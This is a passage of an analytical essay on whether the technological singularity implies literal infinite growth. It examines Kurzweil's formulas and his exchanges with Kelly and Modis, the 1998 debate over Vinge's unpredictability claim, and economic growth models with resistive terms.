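calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

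The table shows what it gives for several dates.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 14 months |
| 2045 | about 2 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |
| 2100 | about 2 × 10⁵⁸ | 4 months |

The doubling time shrinks by a factor of 3.4 every century and never reaches zero, so the formula has no finite-time singularity. Nothing special happens to the curve in 2045 either. Kurzweil chose that date for the Singularity because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be about a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. If he had chosen a threshold of a million times, the date would have been about seven years earlier.

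Kurzweil also estimated that the overall pace of progress was doubling every decade. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that progress in the twentieth century was equivalent to about twenty years at the 2000 rate. He predicted that people would make another twenty years' worth of progress in fourteen years, and then the same amount again in seven.

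In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess continued this series by halving each step. He reached a fifteenth step of about eight hours, some 27 years after the start, and called the result absurd. The steps of 14, 7, 3.5 and so on add up to 28 years, so on this reading progress becomes infinite in 2028. But under Kurzweil's rule, the rate doubles every ten years, not at every step. The steps then last roughly 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and the fifteenth lasts about eleven months and ends in 2044. By 2045 progress would be about 23 times as fast as in 2000. Kurzweil expected the acceleration itself to increase, which would make that figure higher but still finite.

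### The infinities that Kurzweil rejected

In the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), Kurzweil derived his growth law from two quantities, computing power V and the world's knowledge of how to build computers, W. He assumed that V is proportional to W and that computers add to knowledge at a rate proportional to V. Together these give W' = aW, where a is a constant, so knowledge grows exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, as e^(ct), the equation becomes

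W' = a e^(ct) W,

and its solution is W = W₀ exp((a/c) e^(ct)), where W₀ is a constant. This is a double exponential, which is finite at every date.

Kurzweil called the first assumption conservative because, as Moravec had also argued, inventions tend to multiply one another's effects. He showed that under a less conservative assumption, W' = C^W for some constant C above 1, knowledge becomes infinite at t = 1/ln C, which is about 1.44 when C is 2. Knowledge also becomes infinite in finite time if W' is W raised to any power above 1, much as Moravec had argued in their exchange with Vinge.

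Kurzweil rejected these equations because he found it "hard to imagine infinite knowledge" when matter and energy are apparently finite, and because he thought the trends so far matched a double exponential. He proposed W' = W + W ln W instead, where the W ln W term represents a network effect. He argued that when the Internet doubles in size, its value to each user rises but does not double. If that value grows with the logarithm of the number of users, n, the whole network is worth n × log n. Growth under his equation is again a double exponential.

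The trends are weaker evidence than Kurzweil suggests. By his figures, the doubling time of computer speed was roughly three years in 1930, two in 1958 and one in 2000. If it fell by a constant percentage each year, as in a double exponential, it would have been 1.9 years in 1958. If it fell in a straight line, as in hyperbolic growth, it would have been 2.2 years in 1958 and would reach zero in 2035. Both are close to two, so three rounded figures can't show whether computer speed would stay finite or become infinite within a few decades.

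Kurzweil's argument from finite resources is stronger, but it also counts against his formula. He estimated that the universe could support about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second. His formula gives that much computing for $1,000 in about 2131, so by his own figures the formula must fail by then. Kurzweil broadly accepted this. In the 2001 essay he wrote that growth would not approach the physical limits in this century, but they would matter "within a couple of centuries".

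### How he described the Singularity

In *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil defined the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast and with such profound effects that human life is "irreversibly transformed". He wrote that growth rates will look "essentially vertical" before the middle of the century but mathematically "will still be finite". Later in the chapter he explained the mathematical meaning of the word with a graph of 1/x, then repeated that technology will only appear to expand at infinite speed. Most of that passage came from the 2001 essay, so he had ruled out infinite growth before the book's critics raised it.

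Kurzweil's language elsewhere is less careful. In the 2001 essay he wrote that people at the end of the century will be able to expand their thinking "without limit". He also described evolution as moving towards God, whom people have credited with infinite knowledge, intelligence and love, but he added that evolution "never achieves an infinite level".

In the epilogue of his 2005 book, under the heading "How Singular?", Kurzweil wrote that the Singularity "does not achieve infinite levels of computation, memory, or any other measurable attribute". Like a singularity in physics, it "denotes unimaginably large values". He supported the comparison by saying that quantum mechanics rules out infinite values, but physicists have not established this for the centre of a black hole.

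One passage in the epilogue allows for growth without end, but it does not imply that anything becomes infinite at a definite date. Kurzweil speculated that a future civilization might create and colonise other universes, in which case its intelligence could eventually exceed "any specific finite level". He added that mathematicians say exactly this about singularities, but they mean that a function exceeds every level before a particular date or point. A quantity that grows by one unit a year also exceeds any level eventually, and it has no singularity.

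Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, classified Kurzweil in the same way. He listed nine meanings of "singularity" and put Kurzweil under accelerating change, separate from infinite progress, which "few, if any" people considered plausible.

### The exchange with Kevin Kelly

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, made a different objection in 2006. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, on his blog The Technium, he argued that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere, so people at any point on it will think the dramatic part is about to begin. The Singularity would then be an illusion that always appears just ahead of the observer.

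Kelly is right about the curve. If a quantity doubles every year, today's highest point will be at about a thousandth of the height of a graph drawn ten years from now. The part that looks like a cliff today will then look flat. His essay includes a series of graphs by Philip Winston that show this happening repeatedly.

Kurzweil claimed in 2005 that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. But an exponential's shape cannot show where a knee should be, because it grows at the same percentage rate throughout. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis made the same objection in *The Singularity Myth* (2006). He drew one exponential at four vertical scales, and the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7.

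But Kelly also wrote of the "near-vertical asymptote" of an exponential and of the "infinite slope" at the end of the graph. An exponential has no vertical asymptote, and its slope is finite everywhere. If we stretch the graph to fill a square, the curve ends at an angle of about 82 degrees after ten doublings and 87 degrees after thirty. The angle gets closer to 90 degrees with each doubling but never reaches it. Kurzweil had also denied the infinity that Kelly was criticising.

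In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) replied that the metaphor refers to the event horizon of a black hole, not "a point of infinity". He agreed that exponential growth is smooth and looks the same everywhere, but argued that its effects differ from one stage to another. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Three similar doublings about ten years later took the network from 10 million nodes to 80 million and changed life for much of the world.

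The special point in this example comes from the world rather than the curve. *The Six Epochs* gives a simpler example, in which lily pads keep doubling on a lake. The owner goes on holiday when they cover just under 1% of the lake, and seven doublings later they cover all of it. A graph of their growth has no special point, but growth has to stop when the lake is full.

Kurzweil's reply works if the Singularity is a level of machine intelligence. Kelly imagined Benjamin Franklin drawing the same kind of graph in 1800 and concluding that the Singularity was near. But nobody measuring the distance to a fixed level would have concluded that. Kurzweil put the computing power of a human brain at about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. According to his formula, $1,000 in 1900 bought one calculation every 28 hours, about 70 doublings short of that level.

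The reply does not work for Kurzweil's other description of the Singularity, as the "nearly vertical phase of exponential growth". Where an exponential curve looks nearly vertical depends on the scale at which it is drawn, so Kelly's objection to this description is correct.

Kelly and Kurzweil disagreed less than their exchange suggests about whether people would notice the Singularity. Kelly argued that people do not notice such a transition while they are in it. He illustrated this with a joke in which a caveman excitedly announces that he and his companions are talking, and the others have no idea what he means. Kurzweil agreed that the Singularity "is not a discrete event". But he expected unenhanced people to experience it as a rupture, whereas Kelly expected life over the next hundred years to seem ordinary.

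### The "Countdown to Singularity" chart

Kelly's best evidence was "Countdown to Singularity", a chart in *The Six Epochs* that has a different mathematical form from Kurzweil's computing data. It plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each one happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line. The gaps shrink from two billion years, between the origin of life and complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

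Kelly and Kurzweil treated this line as a sign of exponential growth. But exponential growth appears as a straight line only when the time axis is linear and the other axis is logarithmic. On this chart, a straight line with a slope of one means each gap is a fixed fraction of the time left before some date T.

For example, if the fraction is one half and 200 years are left before T, the next gaps are 100, 50 and 25 years. As in Yudkowsky's series of doublings, the infinitely many gaps have a finite sum, here 200 years, so infinitely many milestones fall before T. This is hyperbolic growth, and if it continued it would end in a literal singularity.

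Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, found almost exactly this pattern in a related chart of Kurzweil's. That chart uses 28 "canonical milestones", which Modis had compiled by grouping similar events from different lists. Korotayev's best fit was

milestones per year = 2.054/(2029 − t),

where t is the year. The formula gives about one milestone per billion years two billion years ago, one per millennium in the first century AD and one per century around 1829. In December 2026, with a little over two years left, it gives about one a year, each comparable to the Industrial Revolution.

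Korotayev was baffled that Kurzweil had printed a graph of 1/x a few pages after the chart without noticing that the two have the same form. Korotayev himself did not expect an infinity and read 2029 as an inflection point, after which global evolution would begin to slow.

Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years before the present. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line, the Singularity appeared to be happening already. Kelly reproduced the extended chart and concluded that the Singularity would have appeared to be happening at almost any time in history.

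Kurzweil called this extension "utterly invalid" in his response. He said that a trend line may be extended only if the time axis is linear, the other axis is logarithmic, and new technologies are available to keep the trend going. He meant the Countdown chart to show only that evolution has accelerated.

He is right about the chart itself. Each equal step to the right on its time axis covers a tenth as much time as the last, going from 100 years ago to 10 years ago, then to one year ago and five weeks ago, so the axis never reaches the present or the future. Because the axis counts back from the present, events also appear to accelerate towards the date the chart is drawn, whenever that is.

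His rule about which lines may be extended is less convincing. Korotayev's formula describes the same pattern with ordinary dates, and it reaches infinity in 2029. Extending either this formula or an exponential assumes that the pattern will continue. Kurzweil's appendix gives the better reason not to extend the formula, which is that finite resources rule out an infinite result. Even so, he had titled a hyperbolic trend "Countdown to Singularity", so readers had some excuse for taking the title literally.

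Kelly's conclusion does not follow from the chart either. If Korotayev's formula is right, milestones were about 110 years apart in 1800. A chart that counted back from 1800 by the same standard would level off at gaps of about a century, instead of running straight down towards zero. It would look like Kurzweil's only if people in 1800 had counted more of the minor events of their own time. People probably do overrate recent events, so the argument depends on who chooses the milestones.

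### Modis on the milestones

Kurzweil anticipated the objection that the line depends on his own selection of events. He wrote in *The Six Epochs* that it does not, because fifteen different lists of key events show the same acceleration. Almost all of those lists came from two articles by Modis, who did not think they were strong enough evidence for this claim.

He had collected fourteen lists and tried, with little success, to make them independent. A list by the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer had reached him without dates, so he supplied them himself. Another consisted of his own guesses. The other twelve lists heavily influenced both of these. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted on the Internet for a class. Only Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar" covered the whole timeline with its own dates, and most of the others came from specialists who concentrated on their own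 periods.

Kurzweil's fifteenth list was Modis's average of thirteen of the others, so it added no new evidence. Modis accused him of boasting about fifteen "independent" sources. In the chapter, Kurzweil calls them "different" and never "independent", but his argument depends on their independence.

Even if the lists were fully independent, any 28 milestones from the formation of the Milky Way to the Internet would have to roughly halve the remaining time at each step, on average, because 27 halvings turn ten billion years into about 75. The 2.054 in Korotayev's formula therefore follows largely from the length of the list. At most, the chart can show that the remaining time shrank steadily, and authors who all wrote in the late twentieth century may have produced that steadiness by describing recent events in finer detail. The 2029 date has even weaker support because it depends on the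 last few points. Moving it by thirty years makes no visible difference to a milestone a million years old.

In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis argued that nothing in nature grows exponentially forever and that all natural growth follows an S-curve. The alternative to his own forecast, which he called "exponential", is really hyperbolic, because the gaps between its milestones shrink by a constant factor. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update about twenty years after his original forecast, he wrote that this alternative called for new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018. Counting from 1995, the gaps are 13, 7 and 3 years. If they had kept halving, infinitely many milestones would have arrived by about 2021.

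Modis reported that none of the three milestones had appeared. The next one was not due until about 2033 on his S-curve. This counts against the hyperbolic trend only as far as we trust his judgement of what a milestone is. His original lists came from people looking back over long periods, and someone looking back from 2100 might well count an event from the 2010s that he left out.

Kurzweil accepted that individual technologies follow S-curves. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019, for example, and three-dimensional circuits to take over. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, answered that a chain of small S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which levels off too. But Kurzweil also expected growth to end eventually, when intelligence has filled the universe. Neither of them predicted infinite growth, but they disagreed about how far growth would go before it stopped.

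Modis looked at US oil production, world population and Moore's law, marked by eye the "knee" where each curve seemed to become explosive, and found that less than a hundredfold growth remained after that point. He applied this limit to supercomputers in 2045 and got a ceiling below 10²⁵ calculations per second, compared with Kurzweil's 10⁵⁰ and beyond. The method is fragile because it depends on locating a knee, which Modis says an exponential does not have. If computing's knee came in about 2005, as Kurzweil thought, computing has since broken the hundredfold limit. Kurzweil reports in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing, after adjusting for inflation, as when *The Singularity Is Near* came out.

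### The Singularity Is Nearer

The same figure shows that Kurzweil's old formula had become too optimistic. An 11,200-fold increase in about eighteen years means a doubling roughly every sixteen months. The formula gives an increase of about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023, with a doubling time that falls below a year. Kurzweil now describes the trend from 1939 to 2023 as a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, which is ordinary exponential growth. The newer data fit a finite-time singularity even less well, although he still expects the Singularity in about 2045.

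Kurzweil writes on the first page of the introduction that he uses "singularity" as a metaphor and is not suggesting that "rates of change will actually become infinite", since exponential growth does not imply infinity. He chose the word because it captures "our inability to comprehend such a radical shift" with our present intelligence.

The physics in this passage is imprecise. Kurzweil argues that a black hole does not imply infinity either, because quantum mechanics cannot account for "a truly infinite amount of mass". But a black hole's mass is finite even in general relativity, and the dispute is about the density or curvature at its centre. He also uses that centre to explain the word "singularity", whereas in his earlier reply to Kelly he insisted on the event horizon. He has consistently denied that growth becomes infinite, though he has changed his choice of image over the years.

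Kelly has not changed his mind either. He reposted *The Singularity Is Always Near* in 2026 and added in a note that people still believe they are living through a technological singularity, which he considers "an ongoing illusion". He writes that it will always seem about to happen, even if the "shift point" is already behind us, and so it "never comes". A shift point that people can pass without noticing is close to Kurzweil's 2006 description of a smooth curve that reaches a level at which it transforms the world.

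## Is the future beyond the Singularity really unpredictable?

People probably could not predict each step a much more capable mind would take, but they might still predict some of the results. This distinction matters because Vinge and Kurzweil both denied that anything becomes infinite, so the metaphor depends mainly on the prediction barrier, a point beyond which present models of the future no longer work.

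Vinge made this claim in three versions of different strength. In 1995 he told *Wired* that things are "completely unknowable" beyond the Singularity, which would make any forecast a guess. The LessWrong page *Event horizon thesis* quotes a weaker phrase of his, "our models must be discarded", which leaves room for better models. His 1998 phrase "qualitatively less understandable" is weaker still, because it means only that the future becomes harder to understand.

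Yudkowsky (2007) made a similar distinction within what he called the Event Horizon school, and identified Vinge as its advocate. The school's core claim is that the future will be far weirder than most science fiction, while its strong claim is that the future is "absolutely unpredictable". Yudkowsky pointed out that the strong claim rules out extending Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman machines to make predictions about 2099. Kurzweil's curves extend that far, so his forecasts are compatible only with the core claim.

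### Why a weaker player cannot foresee the moves

The best argument for a barrier to prediction comes from chess. Suppose you could always tell which move Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would make next. You could then play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. Since you don't play that well, you cannot always predict its moves. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, limits the argument to domains too complicated for perfect play. Anyone can learn the best moves in noughts and crosses, so a superintelligence could not surprise us with a better one.

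Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, presents the argument as an impossibility proof. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so no person could accurately predict its decisions.

This proof rules out predicting every decision, but many may still be predictable. A beginner who takes a grandmaster's queen can often guess that the grandmaster will take one back. The proof also ignores how long a prediction would take. A reader of the Arbital entry objected that anyone could find Deep Blue's next move by working through its program on paper. That is true in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so someone who worked through one a minute would need nearly 70,000 years to reproduce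 three minutes of its search.

Damien Sullivan had used the same idea in 1998 to argue that no mind is beyond human comprehension. People can carry out any computation a machine can, given enough time and paper, so he compared superhuman and human minds to two computers with different speeds and memories, rather than to a computer and a wristwatch. He allowed that beings who think a thousand times faster might "swamp us all". His argument is weaker than it looks, because carrying out a computation is not the same as understanding it. Someone who spent 70,000 years working out Deep Blue's move by hand might still not know why it was good.

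This barrier also differs from the one Maxwell described, in which small measurement errors grow until a forecast is useless. The research group AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty in its position by about five, so twelve bounces multiply it by 244 million, and an error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks. Even a superintelligence could not predict the thirteenth bounce if it could measure no more finely than an atom. The chess barrier, by contrast, depends on who is forecasting, since a second copy of Deep Blue could predict the moves that we cannot.

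### The critics of 1998

Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* followed thirteen comments and Vinge's replies with two weeks of open debate on the Extropians' mailing list. Vinge wrote that in earlier conversations, people had mostly doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one. The commentators most often criticized his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

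Nick Bostrom analyzed the concept most carefully, in a comment reprinted with seven others in *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013). He separated the claims of superintelligence, extremely fast progress and unpredictability. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether they were all part of the definition. If superintelligence and fast progress arrived but the future stayed predictable, it would be unclear whether there had been no Singularity or whether there had been one whose nature Vinge had misjudged.

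Bostrom doubted that superintelligence and fast progress would make the future unpredictable. He took "unpredictable" to mean that it is impossible to know anything about the world after the Singularity. If that were so, nobody would have a reason to try to make the Singularity turn out well, because nobody could tell which present actions would help.

He then predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He did not explain why, but matter and energy are useful for almost any purpose, so one can make this forecast while knowing little about what the superintelligence wants. He also thought that if several superintelligences competed, economic reasoning would predict part of their behaviour.

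Bostrom's most ambitious prediction was that the future has a fairly small number of "tracks", one for each set of values that influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears, and that events will follow whichever track they start on to its end. He reasoned that people will create the first superintelligence, or become it, so they should be able to influence its values. With advanced technology, it could then reshape the world to suit those values.

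Bostrom admitted that even someone who knew the right track might know little about where it leads. If the dominant value were pleasure, for example, it might be hard to work out which arrangement of matter produces the most of it, and impossible to imagine how that much pleasure feels. The argument also assumes that the creators make no serious mistake. He mentioned that a superintelligence could end up with unintended values, and imagined one that turns the universe into park benches, but he treated this as an exception. If such mistakes are likely, we can infer much less about the outcome from the creators' values.

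Michael Nielsen argued that a future is completely unpredictable only if we must give every possibility the same probability. The American presidential election of 1996 was uncertain but not unpredictable in this sense, because the evidence beforehand strongly favoured Bill Clinton over Bob Dole. Mitchell Porter joked about the idea of equal probabilities on the mailing list, announcing that he had discovered what would really happen at the Singularity by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin.

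Nielsen thought people could at least rule out some possibilities beyond the Singularity. In 1982 physicists used only facts known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. The limit applies to any machine, however intelligent, and the physicists found it without knowing what such machines would look like. Nielsen conceded that such limits are less interesting than forecasts of social, political and economic life, and he was not sure that anyone could make those forecasts.

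### Goldfish, ants and insects

Vinge liked to say that people would understand superhuman minds no better than a goldfish understands people. Hanson (1998), in *Incomprehensible Minds*, had already objected to a similar comparison with ants, which he thought implied "a terrible failing of our sciences of mind". In his comment for the discussion, he explained that the comparison puts all minds on one scale and assumes that each is baffled by anything far enough above it. Hanson thought the important difference was whether a mind can handle abstract ideas. A goldfish fails to understand us because it understands nothing abstractly. Since people can understand abstract ideas, someone could explain a new kind of mind to them, at least in general terms. He added that groups of people already understand systems too complex for any one member to understand.

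Hal Finney granted that posthumans' mental life might be as far above ours as ours is above an ant's, but he rejected Vinge's conclusion that we therefore couldn't predict what they would do. He argued that although insects probably have no understanding in our sense, they do have a model of the world built into their behaviour. A butterfly behaves as if people were large animals to avoid, and since some people do try to catch butterflies, its model is accurate in a respect that matters to it. Lice, fleas and cockroaches do even better, living off people without knowing anything about our thoughts. Finney concluded that we may likewise be able to predict posthumans in some simple respects.

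His argument refutes the claim that nothing can be known, but it is not very reassuring. The butterfly's model evolved over a very long time, as insects with less suitable behaviour died, whereas people would be meeting superhuman minds for the first time. The model also fails in cases that matter a great deal to the butterfly, which can flee from a net but cannot anticipate that a farmer will plough up the meadow.

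Hanson also objected that the word "unknowable" had become a "mental block" that kept many able people from thinking seriously about what comes after the Singularity, and complained that some of Vinge's fans rebuked anyone who tried. He cited Anders Sandberg, who had compared the vision of people changing into something wholly different and unknowable to the way religious believers close a discussion by calling something "the Will of God". Sandberg thought this vision also made many people feel helpless. These complaints about a habit of thought would be fair even if part of the future were unknowable, because nobody can find out which part without trying to forecast it.

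### What Vinge gave up

Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke those fans. Vinge did not, but answered that he liked to speculate about superhuman minds himself, and that if the transition turns out to be slow, it is "a matter of life and death" that people do so. In a 1996 essay he had also attached, he wrote that the world after the Singularity will be, in one sense, beyond human knowing, then described it at some length. He imagined billions of connected minds that merge for a hard problem and split up afterwards. Losing a competition would not mean death, because the losers' knowledge would stay in use, much as bacteria pass useful genes to one another.

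Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a human-level mind could understand higher ones in a general way. He fell back on what he called the mild form of his claim, that superhuman minds would change the nature of progress and make it harder to know about. He still intuitively favoured the strong form, but was moving towards a more level-headed picture like Hanson's.

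In that picture, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's. It would have extraordinarily good intuition because other parts of the mind would sort through vast amounts of information outside its awareness. People could follow such a mind's reasons about as well as those of a colleague who is usually right but cannot say how.

Hanson wrote on 7 September 1998 that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, though Vinge still liked the word "for some reason". Hanson found it hard to object much to "qualitatively less understandable". He thought the remaining dispute was about timing. In his view, most thoughtful people would agree that a billion years of technical progress could produce a world we can hardly imagine, but Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman machines. By the time Hanson gave up on the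 discussion nine days later, he had concluded that even the timing was not part of Vinge's concept.

The mild claim is also hard to test because Vinge never said how much less understandable the future would be or which kinds of forecast would fail first.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

In 1998 Yudkowsky wrote that neither evolution nor game theory nor the familiar large-scale laws of physics would still be a guide after the Singularity. He later gave a more exact account of what a forecaster can no longer predict. In the essay *Belief in Intelligence* he asks what it means for a weak chess player to believe that Kasparov is better than some ordinary grandmaster. The weak player would guess the same move for both in any position, because the only way to guess is to look for the best move. Yet the belief has content, because it lets the player predict that Kasparov will win.

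His other example is a friend who drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't tell which way your friend will turn at each junction, but you can predict that you will arrive. Astronomers predict the positions of the planets by calculating forward from their current positions, whereas you can predict your arrival without knowing where in the city the drive begins. But you do need to know that your friend wants you to catch the flight, plans well and knows the roads.

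Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* gives this state of mind its name. As we become more confident that a mind is abler than ours, we become less sure of its exact actions and more sure of the outcome. Chess ratings show how far apart the two can be. According to *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, DeepMind's program AlphaZero has a rating of about 3500, compared with about 2500 for a grandmaster. In the Elo rating system, a player who is D points weaker than an opponent should score on average

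1/(1 + 10^(D/400))

points per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. For D = 1,000 this is about 0.003, so AlphaZero should win at least 99 games out of 100. Now suppose that a spectator has an even chance of guessing each of AlphaZero's moves, which is generous. The chance of guessing all of its moves in a 40-move game is one in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. The spectator can be nearly certain who will win and still have no hope of writing down the game in advance.

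The confidence about the result does not come from the guesses about the moves. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary second player, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random according to the probabilities a spectator gives to Deep Blue's possible moves. The spectator's predictions for any single turn are the same for both players, but the spectator expects Deep Blue to win far more often. A move that surprises the spectator is probably a blunder if RandomBlue made it, but if Deep Blue made it, the move is probably better than the spectator realized.

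A reader of Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* made a similar point about an opponent who moves at random. You cannot predict the moves, but you can be fairly confident of winning, and you grow more confident with each odd move. Unpredictable moves are therefore not evidence of intelligence. We forecast the outcome from what we believe about the player's skill and aim.

### How far the chess example carries over

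Anyone who knows the rules of chess knows what Deep Blue is trying to achieve. Nobody has a similar guide to the goals of a superhuman mind, and without knowing those goals, people can predict very little about what it would do from its ability alone. Bostrom tried to fill this gap with his argument about values.

We can forecast some of what a superintelligence would do without knowing its goal. In an example from Arbital, people find a giant alien machine. If they saw superconducting cables in it, they could infer that it moves electricity efficiently, whatever the electricity is for. Bostrom's expanding sphere is a forecast of the same kind. But we can know that a superintelligence will gather energy without knowing what it will do with the energy or what will happen to people.

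Chess is also a closed domain. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. For a mind that acts in the wider world, the only such boundary is the laws of physics.

The Effective Altruism Forum post argues that physics is enough to keep much of the future familiar. A superintelligence would still have to get its energy from somewhere, such as the Sun or the Earth, and carry it to where it is needed, so its power stations would probably be of kinds that people had at least considered. As evidence, the post cites AlphaZero, which learnt chess without seeing any human games yet rediscovered openings that people had played for hundreds of years. Experts can follow most of its moves, and can make sense of some of the puzzling ones by playing out a few variations.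 It also lost 24 of its 1,200 games against Stockfish, then the strongest rival program.

Readers of the post replied that go looks different, and that the lesson changes as games become more complex. In noughts and crosses, a superhuman player has no new strategies to find. Chess leaves some room for strategies that people have missed, and go leaves more. The world is far more complex than go, so this trend supports Vinge on methods, but not on physical limits, which hold however complex the domain is.

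The claim that nothing can be known therefore fails. It is hard even to state consistently, because anyone who calls the new minds more capable is already predicting that they will tend to get what they aim for. The claim that present models fail is true of models that rely on guessing what people would think of next, such as a novelist's picture of a character's plans or a technology forecast that assumes human researchers. It does not apply to models based on physics, or to the expectation that an able mind with a known goal will probably reach it.

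The mildest claim, that the future will be harder to understand, is probably true but does not by itself mark a new point in history. Alexander Chislenko, another of the 1998 commentators, wrote that nobody has an adequate model of present-day civilization, and that most people have already reached the point of unpredictability. Sullivan thought that a real Singularity would have to leave behind even the people at the leading edge who were causing it, and he found that implausible. In a narrow sense this had happened the year before, when Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves without a machine's help, although they knew exactly what it was trying to do.

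## Can growth that reaches infinity in an equation happen in the world?

The number of people, goods or calculations cannot become infinite on a finite planet, but an equation that reaches infinity can still describe their growth well for centuries. It can also give roughly the right date for a large but finite change. Whether it does depends on what slows the growth and how early.

### Felten's objection and Christiano's reply

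Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, argued against a literal singularity in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the first in a series of blog posts from January 2018. He wrote that for the rate of improvement in machine intelligence to become infinite, the doubling time must keep shrinking until it "eventually goes to zero", and he knew of no theoretical reason to expect this. He added that "virtually nothing in the natural or human world" grows faster than exponentially, and that even faster-than-exponential growth need not end in a singularity. He was right on the last point, since a double exponential grows faster than an exponential but is finite at every date.

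The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that nearly every measure of human output had grown faster than exponentially over the long run. Population, for example, once grew by 0.001% a year, later by 0.01%, then by 0.1% and then by 1%. Its doubling time therefore fell from about 69,000 years to 6,900, then 690 and then 70.

Christiano is right about the history. Some stretches were close to exponential, as Yakovenko found for 10,000 to 3000 BCE, but no constant doubling time fits the whole record. But he did not defend a literal infinity. He agreed that growth rates cannot rise indefinitely, and expected progress to slow even before it reached fundamental limits. He asked whether there is room for growth of 10% or 100% a year, which he thought most people would count as a singularity. An economy that grows by 3% a year is 19 times larger after a century. At 10%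 it is nearly 14,000 times larger, and at 100% it grows a thousandfold in a decade.

In his second post for Princeton CITP, Felten argued that machine intelligence might not even grow exponentially. The ratings of chess programs had risen in an almost straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, intelligence might grow at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. Felten called this model plausible but not proven. Vinge had used the same logarithmic relation between hardware and software in his scenario without a Singularity.

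His chess evidence depends on the unit of measurement. On the Elo scale, a player with a 100-point lead should score about 64%, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again. If a program's rating rises linearly, its odds against a fixed opponent therefore rise exponentially, and both are correct descriptions of its progress. Intelligence has no natural unit, as population and money do, so a claim that it will grow linearly, exponentially or to infinity means little until someone says how to measure it.

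### What a resistive term does

Gregory Benford wrote in a 1998 comment on Vinge's idea that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". By resistance he meant that "nothing works perfectly", so glitches and failures of power or support would interrupt any runaway process.

To see what such a term does, take the rule x' = x², which reaches infinity at t = 1 if x starts at 1. Then change it to

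x' = x²(1 − 0.001x).

The expression in brackets is the resistive term. It reduces growth by only a tenth of a percent at the start, by half when x is 500, and to zero when x is 1,000. The table shows when x reaches various sizes under each rule.

| Size reached | Time without resistance | Time with resistance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.501 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.902 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| 500 | 0.998 | 1.005 |
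| 990 | 0.999 | 1.010 |
| Infinity | 1 | never |

At t = 1, when the first formula becomes infinite, the second gives about 184. If one unit of time is a century, the second passes 500 about six months later, then levels off at 1,000. The first formula is therefore nearly right about when the rapid rise happens, even though the real quantity never becomes infinite. Anyone with data only up to x = 100 would struggle to tell the two formulas apart.

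Growth therefore stays finite with Benford's resistive term, but the upheaval still occurs. He conceded something similar when he allowed that a minority might still "go beyond our horizon".

The date survives in this example because the resistance depends on size and stays weak until x is very large. Resistance that limits speed has a different effect. Under the rule

x' = x²/(1 + x/10),

the percentage growth rate rises with x at first but can never exceed a fixed maximum, about eleven times its starting value. At t = 1, x is only 5.7. It takes until about t = 1.5 to reach 184, and from then on growth is almost exactly exponential. Nothing notable happens at the date when the original formula becomes infinite.

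World population was closer to this second case. Its growth rate peaked long before the date given by the 1960 Doomsday equation, and that date passed without incident. A forecaster who wants to accept a diverging model's date but reject its infinity therefore has to know which kind of resistance to expect.

### Why growth models diverge

Felten knew of no theory that would lead one to expect a singularity, but economists have one for population and output. Johansen and Sornette (2001) describe a simple version, published by the economist Michael Kremer in 1993, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. Kremer assumed that for most of history people lived at subsistence level, so better technology increased the population rather than income per person. He also assumed that knowledge grows at a percentage rate proportional to population, because more people have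 more ideas.

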